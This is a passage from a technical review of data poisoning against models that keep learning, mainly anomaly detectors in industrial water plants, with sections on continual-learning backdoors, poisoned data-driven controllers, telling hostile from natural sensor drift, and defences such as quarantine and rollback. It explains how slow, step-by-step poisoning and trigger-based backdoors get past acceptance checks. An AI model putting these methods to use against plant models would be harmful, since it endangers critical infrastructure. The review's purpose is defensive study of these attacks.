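They first changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. The attacker calculated the false data for ordinary gradient descent, but the plant used either Adam or Momentum. In the paper's text, the researchers count 60 combinations, with 32 successes against the original detector. Of those successes, 9 (28%) carried over to Adam and 13 (40%) to Momentum.

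The paper's table has only 30 combinations, with 16 successes against the original detector. Of those 16, 9 (56%) carried over to Adam and 13 (81%) to Momentum. The text may count each combination twice, once for each alternative optimiser, which would double the totals but not the numbers that carried over. If the table is right, hiding the choice of optimiser protects a plant much less than the text implies. In six other combinations, false data failed against the original detector but succeeded against at least one alternative.

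Next, the researchers kept the type of network but changed the length of the stretches of data it took as input. False data calculated for a network with shorter stretches worked on one with longer stretches in 18 of 20 tests. The reverse worked in only 5 of 20.

False data calculated for shorter stretches of readings succeeded against a detector that examined 42 readings at a time, even though interpolation had found no solution for that detector. This seems to conflict with the finding that detectors examining longer stretches often resist poisoning. The false data probably succeeded because the researchers added all of it to the training set at once, without an acceptance rule. The detector could learn to accept the attack from the right data, so part of its resistance in the other tests probably came from rejecting the intermediate steps. A plant would lose that part of the resistance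 if it trained the detector on unscreened data.

In the last experiment, the attacker calculated false data for the autoencoder, but the plant used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the whole series of readings. All 70 attacks failed, including those whose data had worked against the autoencoder.

Even so, the false data reduced the convolutional network's residual for the target attack by about as much as the autoencoder's, but the reduction was too small to hide the attack from that detector. The 70 failures suggest that an attacker who guesses the wrong type of network is much less likely to succeed. They don't prove that the convolutional network is immune, because a different threshold or a longer attack might change the result.

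### How far the results reach

The high success rates depend most on the assumption of white-box knowledge. The researchers could try a false sample on a copy of the detector, retrain the copy and see whether an alert followed. An attacker without such a copy would have to try samples on the plant, where each mistake could raise an alert. The tests on unknown detectors relax this assumption, but they used only artificial signals.

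The retraining schedule also favoured the attacker. The researchers retrained the detector each time they added a false sample to the latest part of the clean training data. A plant that retrains once a month would train on false readings mixed with the effects of other events that month, such as wear, maintenance and changes in production. None of the tests included natural drift of this kind, which could weaken or help the poisoning.

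The detectors followed only three or four of SWaT's 51 signals. In the preprint, adding two signals stopped three of the attacks that had passed at reduced size. In December, attacks succeeded against detectors with as many signals, so adding signals doesn't guarantee safety. But nobody in this line of research tested a detector that followed a whole plant, and the relationships among 50 signals would probably be harder to satisfy than those among four.

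None of the experiments tested poisoning on a physical plant. SWaT and WADI are physical installations, but the researchers used recordings from them. This meant there were no operators to notice that a tank looked fuller than its gauge reported, no technicians to recalibrate a sensor and no independent instruments to check the sensor against. The researchers give cost and safety as reasons for using a simulation, since a thorough study needs hundreds or thousands of runs and some attacks could cause overheating or high pressure.

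No other group is known to have replicated these tests between 2023 and 2026 either, although Kravchik's group at Ben-Gurion University has published its code. Ozbek and colleagues noted in August 2026 that corruption of training data for industrial detectors has been studied much less than evasion. For poisoning through online retraining, they cite only the 2021 and 2022 papers by Kravchik's group. Until someone repeats the tests with another detector and another plant's data, the success rates are known only for one family of small autoencoders under conditions that mostly favoured the attacker.

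## Do the findings extend to other models that keep learning?

The experiments on industrial detectors used small networks retrained on recent data. Some plants may instead use lifelong learning, or update models that forecast and control. Researchers have poisoned most of these kinds of models, but rarely in small steps that each had to pass a check.

### Do methods against forgetting resist poisoning?

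Suppose a replay detector for the tank takes half the data in every update from a permanent store of genuine readings around 500 mm, and an adversary controls all the new readings. The centre then settles at 520 mm, the same limit as when an adversary falsifies half of all readings. It doesn't drift indefinitely, because the stored readings don't have to pass the acceptance rule again.

The limit disappears if false readings gradually replace the correct ones in the store. Replay can then preserve the damage even after a technician repairs the sensor. If the stored readings average 515 mm, the centre stays near 507.5 mm after the repair while those readings remain. Without replay, it would return to 500 mm.

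A second approach adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier learning:

$$\text{Loss}(\theta)=\text{Loss}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-a_i)^2.$$

Here $a_i$ is the earlier value of parameter $\theta_i$, $F_i$ is the parameter's estimated importance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence both use this penalty but estimate importance differently.

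The tank's average has one parameter. With squared error and an importance of 1, a reading $x$ moves it from $a$ to $a+(x-a)/(1+\lambda)$. If $a$ is always the previous centre, a $\lambda$ of 99 gives the usual update weight of 0.01, and 300 readings at the edge of the accepted band still move the centre 60 mm. If $a$ is fixed at 500 mm, the centre can't settle more than $20/\lambda$ mm above that level. A $\lambda$ of 1 gives the same 20 mm limit as the replay example, but the centre then follows only half of any genuine change.

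A penalty on parameter change also protects false values once the plant treats a poisoned model as earlier knowledge. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) trained a small network on five successive handwritten-digit recognition tasks. Their measure of parameter change averaged 3.93 under EWC and 9.52 under a replay method, so EWC's penalty kept the parameters closer to their earlier values, whatever the network had learned.

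Like penalties, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no stored examples. It runs the new data through the old model and trains the new model to reproduce the old outputs while it learns the new task. This slows any change, hostile or not. But if the old model already accepts a false pattern, the new model learns from its outputs to accept it too, and there are no stored clean examples to counteract this.

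### Poisoning a single task

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, tested example-free methods on photographs. The model learned to recognise new classes of object in a series of tasks. The attacker could alter the images of one task but had no access to the model and no knowledge of the other tasks.

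The researchers split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks and corrupted the third. The main attacks simply blurred images, either throughout that task or in half of its classes. The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Training method | Blurred classes in task 3 | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | None | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
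| All tasks at once | Both | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 |
| All tasks at once | One | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 |
| LwF | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| LwF | Both | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
| LwF | One | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| Simple replay | None | 73.9 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| Simple replay | Both | 74.7 | 0.0 | 86.9 |

Under LwF, blurring one class damaged the other tasks far more than blurring both. With only one class blurred, the network could tell the two apart by sharpness instead of learning what the objects looked like. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that such shortcuts also hinder later learning.

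Replay protected the other tasks but not the poisoned one. Every other image was sharp, so the network could probably recognise the blurred classes by their blur, and it then failed on sharp test images of the same objects. Accuracy on the poisoned task was already 0.1% when training on it ended, so later replay of the stored blurred images didn't cause the failure. Pawlak and colleagues note that replay had an unrealistic advantage, because the attacker could corrupt only one task and all the images stored from earlier tasks were clean.

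The damage also depended on the learning method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two blurring attacks reduced LwF's overall accuracy from 48.8% to between 39% and 40%. EWC lost at most about two points, and its accuracy on later tasks hardly changed. But EWC scored only 33.9% without an attack, so the small drop may reflect poor learning more than robustness.

Making LwF's constraint ten times stronger reduced the loss on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 points but increased the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1, so a setting that protects some tasks can make others more vulnerable.

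These attacks were not slow, because they needed to corrupt almost every image in the chosen classes. Corrupting 80% of them did much less damage. The model also had no acceptance rule. Such a rule would be hard to apply here, because each task consists of unfamiliar classes and a filter that admits only familiar data would reject legitimate tasks. A plant has the same difficulty when it adds a new operating condition to its detector.

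Pawlak and colleagues also propose a way to detect a poisoned task:

1. Save the model before it trains on the task.
2. After training, run the task's data through both the saved and the new model, and measure how far the average activity in each layer has moved.
3. Add up these differences across the layers, and compare how steeply the total rises with the rise for an early task known to be clean.
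4. If the new rise is steeper, restore the saved model and skip the task.

At one threshold, the method detected 80% of tasks with every class blurred and 60% of those with half the classes blurred. Pawlak and colleagues say that 8% of the test tasks were poisoned, but their reported scores are consistent with 20 poisoned tasks out of 65, or 31%, and one false alarm. If only one update in 500 were hostile, as in the hypothetical plant above, only about one alarm in 15 would be genuine at the same error rates. The method also flags unusually large changes within one task, which a slow attacker would avoid.

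*PACOL* (2023) supports the broader concern. In its image experiments, mislabeling training examples did significantly more damage in continual learning than in ordinary offline training.

### Backdoors that survive updates

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. This resembles a poisoned detector that classifies a target attack as normal but still classifies ordinary readings correctly.

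Continued learning can erase a backdoor. Guo and colleagues tested three established kinds of backdoor on an image classifier trained with Learning without Forgetting, and all three failed after two or three further tasks. They then designed backdoors that rely on the parts of a network that change least. These kept high success rates under several continual learning methods, but the attacker had to tamper with the training code or control the training of a whole task, which is much more influence than an attacker gets by falsifying a sensor.

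The preprint *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (Salish and Kuniyilh, 2026) examines a setting closer to industry. It covers connected devices and cyber-physical systems, which combine computers with physical equipment. The attacker controls some devices and adds a trigger to part of their normal training data, so that the model later classifies anomalous data containing the trigger as normal.

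The preprint's claim that continual learning strengthens backdoors is a hypothesis, because it doesn't compare continual with ordinary training. It argues that replay and parameter penalties would preserve the backdoor but doesn't test this. The model learned two classes, normal and anomalous, and the preprint reports no test of the backdoor after the model learned further tasks. The evidence about industrial control systems is also limited, since the data are network traffic from 420 computers and 30 servers, with no measurements of a physical process.

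The scores are also hard to interpret. With triggers in 20% of the normal training data, the F1 score on clean data was 0.93 in the preprint's table but 0.91 in its text, compared with 0.94 without an attack. Unexpectedly, smaller shares of triggered data lowered the score more, to 0.87 at 5%. Salish and Kuniyilh attribute the good score at 20% to the way they generate the trigger, but that doesn't explain why smaller shares lower the score more.

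### Online poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the learning model as a machine that the attacker steers. At step $t$ the model has parameters $\theta_t$, an honest data point $z_t$ arrives, and the attacker replaces it with $a_t$. The model then updates to $\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,a_t)$. The attacker tries to minimise

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[\mu\,h(\theta_t)+p(z_t,a_t)\big],$$

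where $h$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $p$ is the cost of altering the data point, $\mu$ weighs the two, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less.

In the simplest test, the model tracked two centres, and each data point moved them at most 1% of the way towards it, much like the tank detector. Without an attack, the total cost over 500 steps was 3,643. An attacker who minimised only the immediate cost reduced this just to 3,372. One who planned ahead reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew all future data. Planning also worked best on ten other problems that used public datasets on subjects such as banknotes, tumours and handwritten digits.

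The planners made large changes early and then small ones to hold the model in place. This isn't slow poisoning, because nothing rejected a large change. Slow steps are worthwhile only when the attacker needs to avoid alerts. If the tank detector had no acceptance rule, one report of 6,500 mm would move its centre the full 60 mm.

Even without such a rule, early changes aren't always best. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), attacks that used the order of the data did much better than attacks that didn't. Their changes clustered at the beginning on two datasets but were more spread out on two sets of images.

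*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes a problem closer to slow poisoning. The attacker first prepares the model over many updates, without letting its validation error rise by more than a fixed tolerance. A final corrupted batch then causes the damage. The limit applies to the updated model rather than to each data point, so it resembles a plant's test of each new model before use. Passing such a test doesn't show that the model is safe from the next batch.

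### Controllers built from data

A poisoned controller can fail because it misjudges how strongly the plant responds. Suppose a pump really changes the tank's level by $b$ mm for each second it runs, but the controller has learned $\hat b$. To correct an error of $e$ mm, it runs the pump for $e/\hat b$ seconds, which leaves an error of

$$e_{\text{new}}=\left(1-\frac{b}{\hat b}\right)e.$$

If $\hat b=b$, the error disappears in one step. If $\hat b$ is less than half of $b$, every correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct, so the level swings more and more widely.

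*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) tested a more elaborate version of this in simulation. Engineers record a plant's commands and responses during an experiment, then calculate a controller directly from the recording. An attacker alters the recording once, within a limit on the total size of the changes, to make the resulting controller perform badly.

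The simulated plant was a flexible mechanical transmission, a standard test case in control engineering, and each recording had 512 data points. In recordings made with random test commands, altering the commands by up to 10% and the responses by up to 5.7% made 75.2% of the resulting control loops unstable. With a 20% limit on the commands, 88.9% were unstable. Random noise did comparatively little harm.

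When the attacker altered only the responses, at most 0.2% of the loops became unstable. This result matters for the industrial threat model because the attacker there falsifies sensors but not the stored commands. Russo and Proutiere tested changes to the responses only up to 5.7%, so larger ones might still succeed.

The results also varied with the experiment the engineers ran. When they used a single step command, the share of unstable loops peaked at 47.1% and sometimes fell as the attacker's limit rose. Russo and Proutiere point out that their attacker maximised the controller's error and did not aim directly for instability.

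More recent work strengthens the case against trusting a single recording. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows how to construct offline attacks that are guaranteed to destabilise the control loop. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove that if some of the stored measurements are unprotected, it is impossible to tell from the dataset alone whether someone has poisoned them. Their proposed controller starts with protected data and rebuilds the rest from live measurements. This works in their simulations but would help little against an adversary who falsifies the live measurements.

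These attacks all target stored data. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) describes an attack that alters live measurements, but the altered measurements affect only the controller's current decision, so the attack is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

A controller might be harder to poison slowly than a detector, because the plant has to run on every intermediate version of the controller. In the tank example, when $\hat b$ has fallen to 56% of $b$, each correction overshoots by almost 80% of the error. The loop is still stable, but operators would see the level oscillating. An attacker could avoid this warning only if the controller's behaviour stayed acceptable until the last update.

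### Forecasters and virtual sensors

Power companies forecast electricity demand, or load, from past demand and the weather. According to the review *Data Poisoning* (2024), Liang and colleagues altered the load records, the temperature records or both in the training data, and all three attacks worked despite detectors meant to catch corrupted data. This is direct evidence that forecasting models in an essential industry are vulnerable to poisoning, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could poison them gradually.

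*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) studies a simpler attack in which someone raises a random share of past load values by a set percentage. Raising 30% of the values by 20% increases the average by 6%, so a forecaster trained on them tends to overestimate demand. The study counters this with a regression method that gives outliers less influence. The method suits corruption that stands out from the unaltered data, but a slow attacker tries to avoid creating outliers.

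Some attacks on load forecasters are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs at the time of the forecast and leave the training data unchanged. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes one.

Accurate meter readings soon expose a poisoned forecast, but if the adversary has falsified the readings too, the forecast can match them even though both are wrong.

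*Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems* (2019) notes that the models behind virtual sensors degrade, so they also need updating. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a virtual sensor through retraining, or one that gradually poisons a retrained load forecaster.

A toy example suggests that accurate labels might not be enough to protect a virtual sensor. Suppose the sensor estimates a product's concentration as a multiple of temperature, and the plant retrains it on laboratory measurements. The true temperature is 100 °C and the true concentration is 20%. If a false temperature reading drifts up to 110 °C, retraining lowers the multiplier and the estimate stays at 20%, so comparing it with the laboratory results doesn't reveal the error. When the reading returns to 100 °C, the estimate drops to 18.2% although the product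 hasn't changed. A second thermometer would reveal the false reading earlier.

### What carries over

The table compares the main results with the industrial detector experiments.

| Study | Data | Was the poisoning gradual? | Did each step have to pass a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kravchik and colleagues | Recorded and simulated plant signals | Yes, in most successful attacks | Yes |
| Pawlak and colleagues | Photographs | No, one task | No |
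| Salish and Kuniyilh | Computer network traffic | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Artificial and public non-industrial data | Many updates, with large changes early | No, but larger changes cost more |
| Russo and Proutiere | Simulated mechanical transmission | No, one recording | No, only a limit on total change |
| *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* | Electricity load | No, one training set | No |

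Researchers have shown that poisoning also works against continual learners, controllers and load forecasters. The findings on slow poisoning, however, extend to other models only by analogy so far. The analogy is strongest for other anomaly detectors that choose their own training data, because they have the same feedback that lets small changes add up. It is weaker for forecasters and controllers, because their mistakes can show up in later measurements or in the plant's behaviour.

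## Can hostile drift be told from natural drift?

Tests that use only the readings, such as ADWIN, can't tell hostile drift from natural drift when both produce the same readings. The methods proposed so far therefore depend either on attackers leaving unusual patterns or on information that attackers can't falsify.

### Two sensors with the same record

Suppose deposits on the tank's level sensor make it read 0.1 mm higher each day. A separate float switch controls the pump, so the water stays at 500 mm while the reported level rises to 507 mm over ten weeks. Now suppose the sensor is clean and an adversary adds the same 0.1 mm a day to its signal. The historian stores the same numbers in both cases, so a longer record or a larger neural network can't reveal the difference.

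Natural and hostile records usually overlap only in part. Let $P_N$ and $P_H$ be the probabilities with which natural and hostile drift produce each possible record. For any test,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le d(P_N,P_H),$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record. If the distance is 0.1 and the plant tolerates false alarms on 1% of natural changes, even the best test catches at most 11% of hostile ones.

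An attacker can make hostile drift harder to tell from natural drift by copying the pace and noise of real fouling, but the copied drift must also move the signal in the direction the attack needs. If deposits only raise the reading, they can't disguise an attack meant to make the detector accept very low levels. The limit on telling the two kinds of drift apart therefore matters most where natural drift and the planned attack move a signal in the same direction.

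Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, observes that most definitions of drift do not specify which part of the process has changed. Barboza experimented with structural causal models, sets of equations that describe how each variable arises from its causes, and found that drifts with different causes produce distinct patterns. These patterns may help engineers tell natural causes apart, but an adversary can imitate the pattern of a natural cause. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) concludes that monitoring alone cannot close the gaps in evidence that evasion and poisoning leave in fraud detection.

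A standard drift alarm may have little connection with poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) used a detector that measures the spacing between a classifier's errors, on data from networks of connected devices. When the attack flipped labels, none of the alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. In one test with added noise, 1 of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample for an ordinary model, and 1 of 2 for a model trained to resist attacks. Exact coincidence is a strict measure, though, because a detector may react some time after the poisoned data arrive.

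### What outside information adds

A second, untampered gauge on the tank would still read 500 mm when the first reads 507 mm. This rules out a real rise in the water, but it doesn't separate fouling from falsification, since both leave the same 7 mm gap. A technician can clean the sensor, and if the gap disappears, fouling is the likely cause. If the sensor's own display reads 500 mm while the historian stores 507 mm, something between them has changed the number. Calibration records also help, because a sensor cleaned and checked yesterday should not already be 7 mm out.

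For retraining, the cause of the drift matters less than whether the reading is accurate. A detector shouldn't learn from a level reading that is 7 mm off, whether the drift is hostile or natural. The cause matters more when operators decide how to respond, because cleaning the sensor would leave an attacker in the system.

A mass balance compares the change in the tank's contents with the flows:

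$$A\,\Delta h = V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}},$$

where $A$ is the tank's floor area, $\Delta h$ the change in level, and $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ the volumes that have entered and left. With a floor area of 2 m², each millimetre is 2 litres. Suppose 1,000 litres an hour pass through the tank. If the sensor falsely reports a fall of 200 mm within an hour, 400 litres are unaccounted for, and the flow meters should expose the error easily.

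The slow rise of 7 mm is much harder to detect with a mass balance. It corresponds to 14 litres out of 1.68 million over the ten weeks, so the flow meters would have to be accurate to about one part in 120,000. A meter that reads 0.5% high would by itself create a discrepancy of 5 litres every hour. Comparing totals over a longer period doesn't remove this constant bias, because it accumulates too. The mass balance is therefore more useful against an abrupt target attack than against the slow poisoning that prepares for it. A second gauge is better for detecting the poisoning.

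### False instances and false concepts

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) divides hostile drift into two types. One is the instance-based attack, in which the adversary inserts individual corrupted examples with wrong labels or altered values. On the tank, these could be isolated readings of 580 mm among ordinary ones. Outlier detection may catch them if they are rare. They don't usually trigger a false drift alarm, but they can distort the model's response to a real change.

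In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent pattern, such as a run of readings around 530 mm with realistic noise, as if an operator had raised the target. No single reading looks odd beside the others. The attack can trigger a false drift alarm and make the model adapt to a change that never happened. It can also contradict a real change and cancel the model's adaptation to it.

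Slow poisoning is closer to the concept-based type, because its readings agree with one another at every stage. But like natural incremental drift, it moves through many intermediate patterns, and the taxonomy has no separate category for it.

Korycki and Krawczyk expect natural drift to become increasingly common as the stream continues, while hostile data may come and go and usually make up a small share of the data. This is plausible when an attacker is one of many contributors, but it fails for a hijacked level sensor, whose readings are all false and may keep moving in one direction for months.

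### A drift detector that discounts suspicious data

Their detector is based on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network with a layer of visible units $v$ that hold the data and a layer of hidden units $h$ that capture patterns in them. Units connect only to units in another layer, which is why the machine is "restricted". Korycki and Krawczyk add a third layer, $z$, for the class label. The network gives every combination of values an energy,

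$$E(v,h,z)=-\sum_i a_iv_i-\sum_j b_jh_j-\sum_k c_kz_k-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}v_ih_j-\sum_{j,k}u_{jk}h_jz_k,$$

and a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. The parameters $a$, $b$ and $c$ belong to single units, and $w$ and $u$ to the connections between them. Training adjusts all of them so that combinations resembling the data have low energy and therefore high probability.

To detect drift, the system repeats these steps:

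1. Pass a small batch of new examples through the network and reconstruct their values and labels from the hidden layer.
2. Measure the average reconstruction error over the batch.
3. Fit a trend to the errors of recent batches.
4. Test whether the earlier trend helps to predict the new one, and report drift if it doesn't.

Two additions are meant to keep false data from corrupting the network. One reduces the influence of extreme examples on each training update. The other adds a noise model and a switch for every visible unit to the energy function, so that the network can ignore values that look corrupted.

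Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on six artificial and six real data streams, each with at least a million examples. The real streams covered protein structure, particle physics, laboratory sensors and network attacks, but no industrial control system. For instance-based attacks, they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples. For concept-based attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each. They compared their detector with five existing drift detectors, using the same type of decision tree as the classifier each time.

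Their detector scored best on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack. The table shows four of the real streams.

| Stream | Wrong labels: best rival | Wrong labels: new detector | False concepts: best rival | False concepts: new detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory sensors | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Attacks on connected devices | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Network intrusion | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
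| Protein structure | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The scores are useful for ranking the detectors, but their values are hard to interpret. The paper's formula measures the share of accuracy lost under attack, so a high score should be bad, yet the paper treats high scores as good. The accuracy results, as the paper describes them, support the ranking. Under false concepts, accuracy fell below random guessing with the rival detectors but stayed high with the new one.

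The coherence of the poisoned examples mattered more than their number. The false concepts contained at most 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the smallest stream, but did more damage than wrong labels on up to a quarter of all examples. Removing parts of the detector showed that the limit on extreme examples helped more against wrong labels, while the noise model helped more against false concepts. Without either addition, the network was only slightly better than the methods it was compared with.

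These tests included natural drift alongside the false data, so they address this question. However, the detector used labels. It still ranked first throughout when Korycki and Krawczyk labeled only 5% to 30% of examples, but a plant that retrains on unflagged readings may have no labels. Both additions also discount data that look unusual to the current network, which gives little protection against an attacker who keeps every step close to the data the network has already learned.

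### Keeping part of the model from the attacker

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish hostile drift by the attacker's aim. Natural drift happens regardless of which classifier is in use, but an attacker changes the data in response to the classifier and benefits only if it fails. A drift detector can therefore look for changes that would help someone deceive the model in use.

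An earlier method for detecting drift counted how many new samples fell where the classifier was uncertain. An attacker can defeat it by learning what the classifier accepts and submitting only samples it will accept with confidence. A newer method, Predict-Detect, trains two classifiers on separate sets of features. Users see the answers of one, and the other stays hidden. The attacker can study the visible classifier by sending it test samples, but can't learn from its answers how the hidden one uses the other features.

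The system tracks how often the two disagree:

$$D_t=\lambda D_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,m_t,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if they disagree about sample $t$ and 0 if they agree, and $\lambda$, a number just below 1, sets how slowly the average changes. If $D_t$ moves more than three standard deviations from its normal value, the system requests correct labels for the next few hundred samples. It retrains only if those labels confirm that accuracy has dropped.

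Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets. Each stream had 20,000 samples, and the main attack began halfway through. The table shows accuracy in per cent over the whole stream.

| Data | No updating | Earlier method | Predict-Detect | Every sample labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2 | 74.2 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3 | 73.9 | 96.5 | 97.7 |
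| Phishing pages | 68.9 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9 | 71.7 | 92.9 | 95.6 |

Predict-Detect needed labels for only 2.5% of the samples in these tests. In longer streams with five successive attacks, it detected all five on every dataset, while the earlier method reported no attacks on two datasets and two attacks on the others.

These were all evasion attacks, and Sethi and Kantardzic leave attacks on retraining to further research. Their system retrained on labels they assumed were correct. They also kept the legitimate samples free of drift, so the tests show that the method detects hostile drift, but not that it can tell hostile drift from natural drift.

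In a plant, the hidden model might monitor the tank through flow and pump power while the visible one uses the level sensor. If the attacker could falsify only the level reading, the hidden model would not follow the false drift, and the two models' estimates would diverge. But they would also diverge if the level sensor became fouled. A white-box attacker would know about both models, so the protection would have to come from signals the attacker can't change rather than from secrecy.

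### Recognising a sensor by its noise

Small manufacturing differences give each sensor slightly different noise. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) used this noise as a fingerprint to check whether a signal came from the expected device. They recorded level sensors while no water was entering or leaving the tank, and flow meters while water was being pumped. They cut each recording into short stretches, mostly two minutes long, and described each stretch by eight statistics, including its average, spread and main frequencies. They then trained a support vector machine to identify which sensor had produced each stretch.

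The tests covered 44 sensors, 21 of them in the SWaT and WADI water testbeds. The method identified the correct sensor with 90% accuracy among three ultrasonic level sensors, 92.5% among eight pressure transmitters, and 96% and 98.2% in two groups of four flow meters. The ultrasonic sensors' fingerprints remained usable over six months, even when the researchers moved the sensors to other tanks.

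An accuracy of 90% is too low to justify an alarm based on a single stretch of data. A plant that checked one sensor every two minutes would get about 72 wrong results a day. It would have to combine many checks before acting, but the delay matters less when the attack is slow.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could replay recorded noise or learn to imitate it, and they propose a challenge-response scheme to counter this. They also argue that a stealthy attacker will inevitably change the noise. That claim seems too strong for slow poisoning, because adding 0.1 mm a day to genuine readings changes their average but hardly affects their spread or frequencies. The average is one of the eight statistics, but it also changes when the water level changes. Fingerprints therefore look more useful for detecting a replaced sensor or an invented signal than for detecting a small offset.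 Deposits might also alter a sensor's noise, so a changed fingerprint would not prove an attack.

### When several related signals are false

Physical checks assume that at least one of the compared signals is genuine. Let $x$ be the plant's true state, $H$ the relation between that state and the sensors' readings, and $a$ the false amounts that an attacker adds:

$$y=Hx+a.$$

If the attacker can add $a=Hc$ to the readings for some change of state $c$, then $y=H(x+c)$. These are the readings the plant would produce in state $x+c$, so no check based on $H$ can detect the attack. With two gauges on the tank, adding 7 mm to one makes them disagree, but adding 7 mm to both looks like a real rise in level. A mass balance could reveal a large false rise, unless the attacker also falsifies a flow meter to match.

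So an extra sensor is useful only if it is hard to compromise along with the others. It also helps if the attacker doesn't know $H$ well. Kravchik's group, for example, needed a trained model of the simulated chemical plant to make their false readings fit the other signals.

*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) tests two ways to detect an attack on a simulated fluoridation process. The attacker builds a model of the process from its signals, then changes the commands to move the process to a different target and changes the sensor readings to hide the effect. The study compared CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until their total passes a limit, with PASAD, which learns the normal structure of a signal and measures departures from it. PASAD was more reliable, especially with noisy sensors and an inexact process model, while CUSUM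 was less effective against gradual attacks.

The result suggests that an attacker whose concealment is imperfect can still leave detectable traces. But the process was a simplified simulation, and the attack altered commands and readings during operation rather than poisoning a detector through retraining.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No detector from these two years appears to have been tested against gradual, adaptive poisoning of industrial data, although a brief search could have missed one. The most closely related studies cover only parts of the problem.

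*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks on drift detectors. The attacker had to make a classifier accept malware and also keep it off a list of the most drifted samples, usually 500, that a human analyst would inspect. Poisoning the classifier alone succeeded at least 87% of the time across the numbers of poisoned samples tested. But adding more poisoned samples sometimes reduced the attack's overall success against drift detectors built on an autoencoder. The autoencoder had to distinguish all the poisoned samples in a limited space, so it pushed them away from the centre of the harmless class, which made them look more like drift.

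This supports combining models with different training goals, because a change that gets past one may make the other more likely to raise an alarm. But the attacker poisoned the models in a single round, so the study doesn't show whether poisoning them in smaller steps over many rounds would avoid this.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests gradual change against monitors that track how well an agent's internal model predicts what happens next. Drift that oscillated evenly around zero went unnoticed, and some fragile agents failed before any internal monitor responded. Even without drift, CUSUM raised alarms more than 95% of the time because the model's ordinary errors were not steady. The drift in these tests was artificial and did not adapt to the monitor. An even oscillation would leave the tank detector's average almost where it began, so steady drift in one direction is more relevant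 to slow poisoning.

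## How can a plant keep updating its models and limit the damage?

A plant that can't reliably tell hostile drift from natural drift can still limit how far either kind moves its models. It can do this when it admits new data, fits the model, approves an update, or recovers from a bad one. Researchers have tested some of the defences below, though mostly outside industrial plants. The rest are engineering advice based on reasoning and on practice with other software.

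| Stage | Defence | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting data | Quarantine | Engineering advice | The model lags behind the plant |
| Admitting data | Provenance and suspicion scores | Tests on computer logs | Data from exposed sources may never enter training |
| Fitting the model | Robust statistics | Tests on poisoned network traffic | Rare but genuine conditions count for little |
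| Fitting the model | Two detectors | One test on artificial signals | Possibly more false alarms |
| Approving the update | Limits on each step and on total change | Arithmetic on simple models | Regular checks by technicians |
| Approving the update | Replay of known attacks | Engineering advice | Upkeep of a library of attacks |
| Recovering | Stored versions and rollback | A test on image classifiers; advice for plants | A restored model may be out of date |

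### Admitting new data

A quarantine keeps new readings out of training for a while, so that engineers can still discard them if later evidence shows a problem. Suppose a technician checks the tank's level sensor against a dipstick once a month. The plant could release a month's readings for training only if the sensor is accurate at the checks on both ends of that month. If the sensor reads 7 mm high at the second check, the engineers discard the month's readings, whatever the cause, and have no model update to undo.

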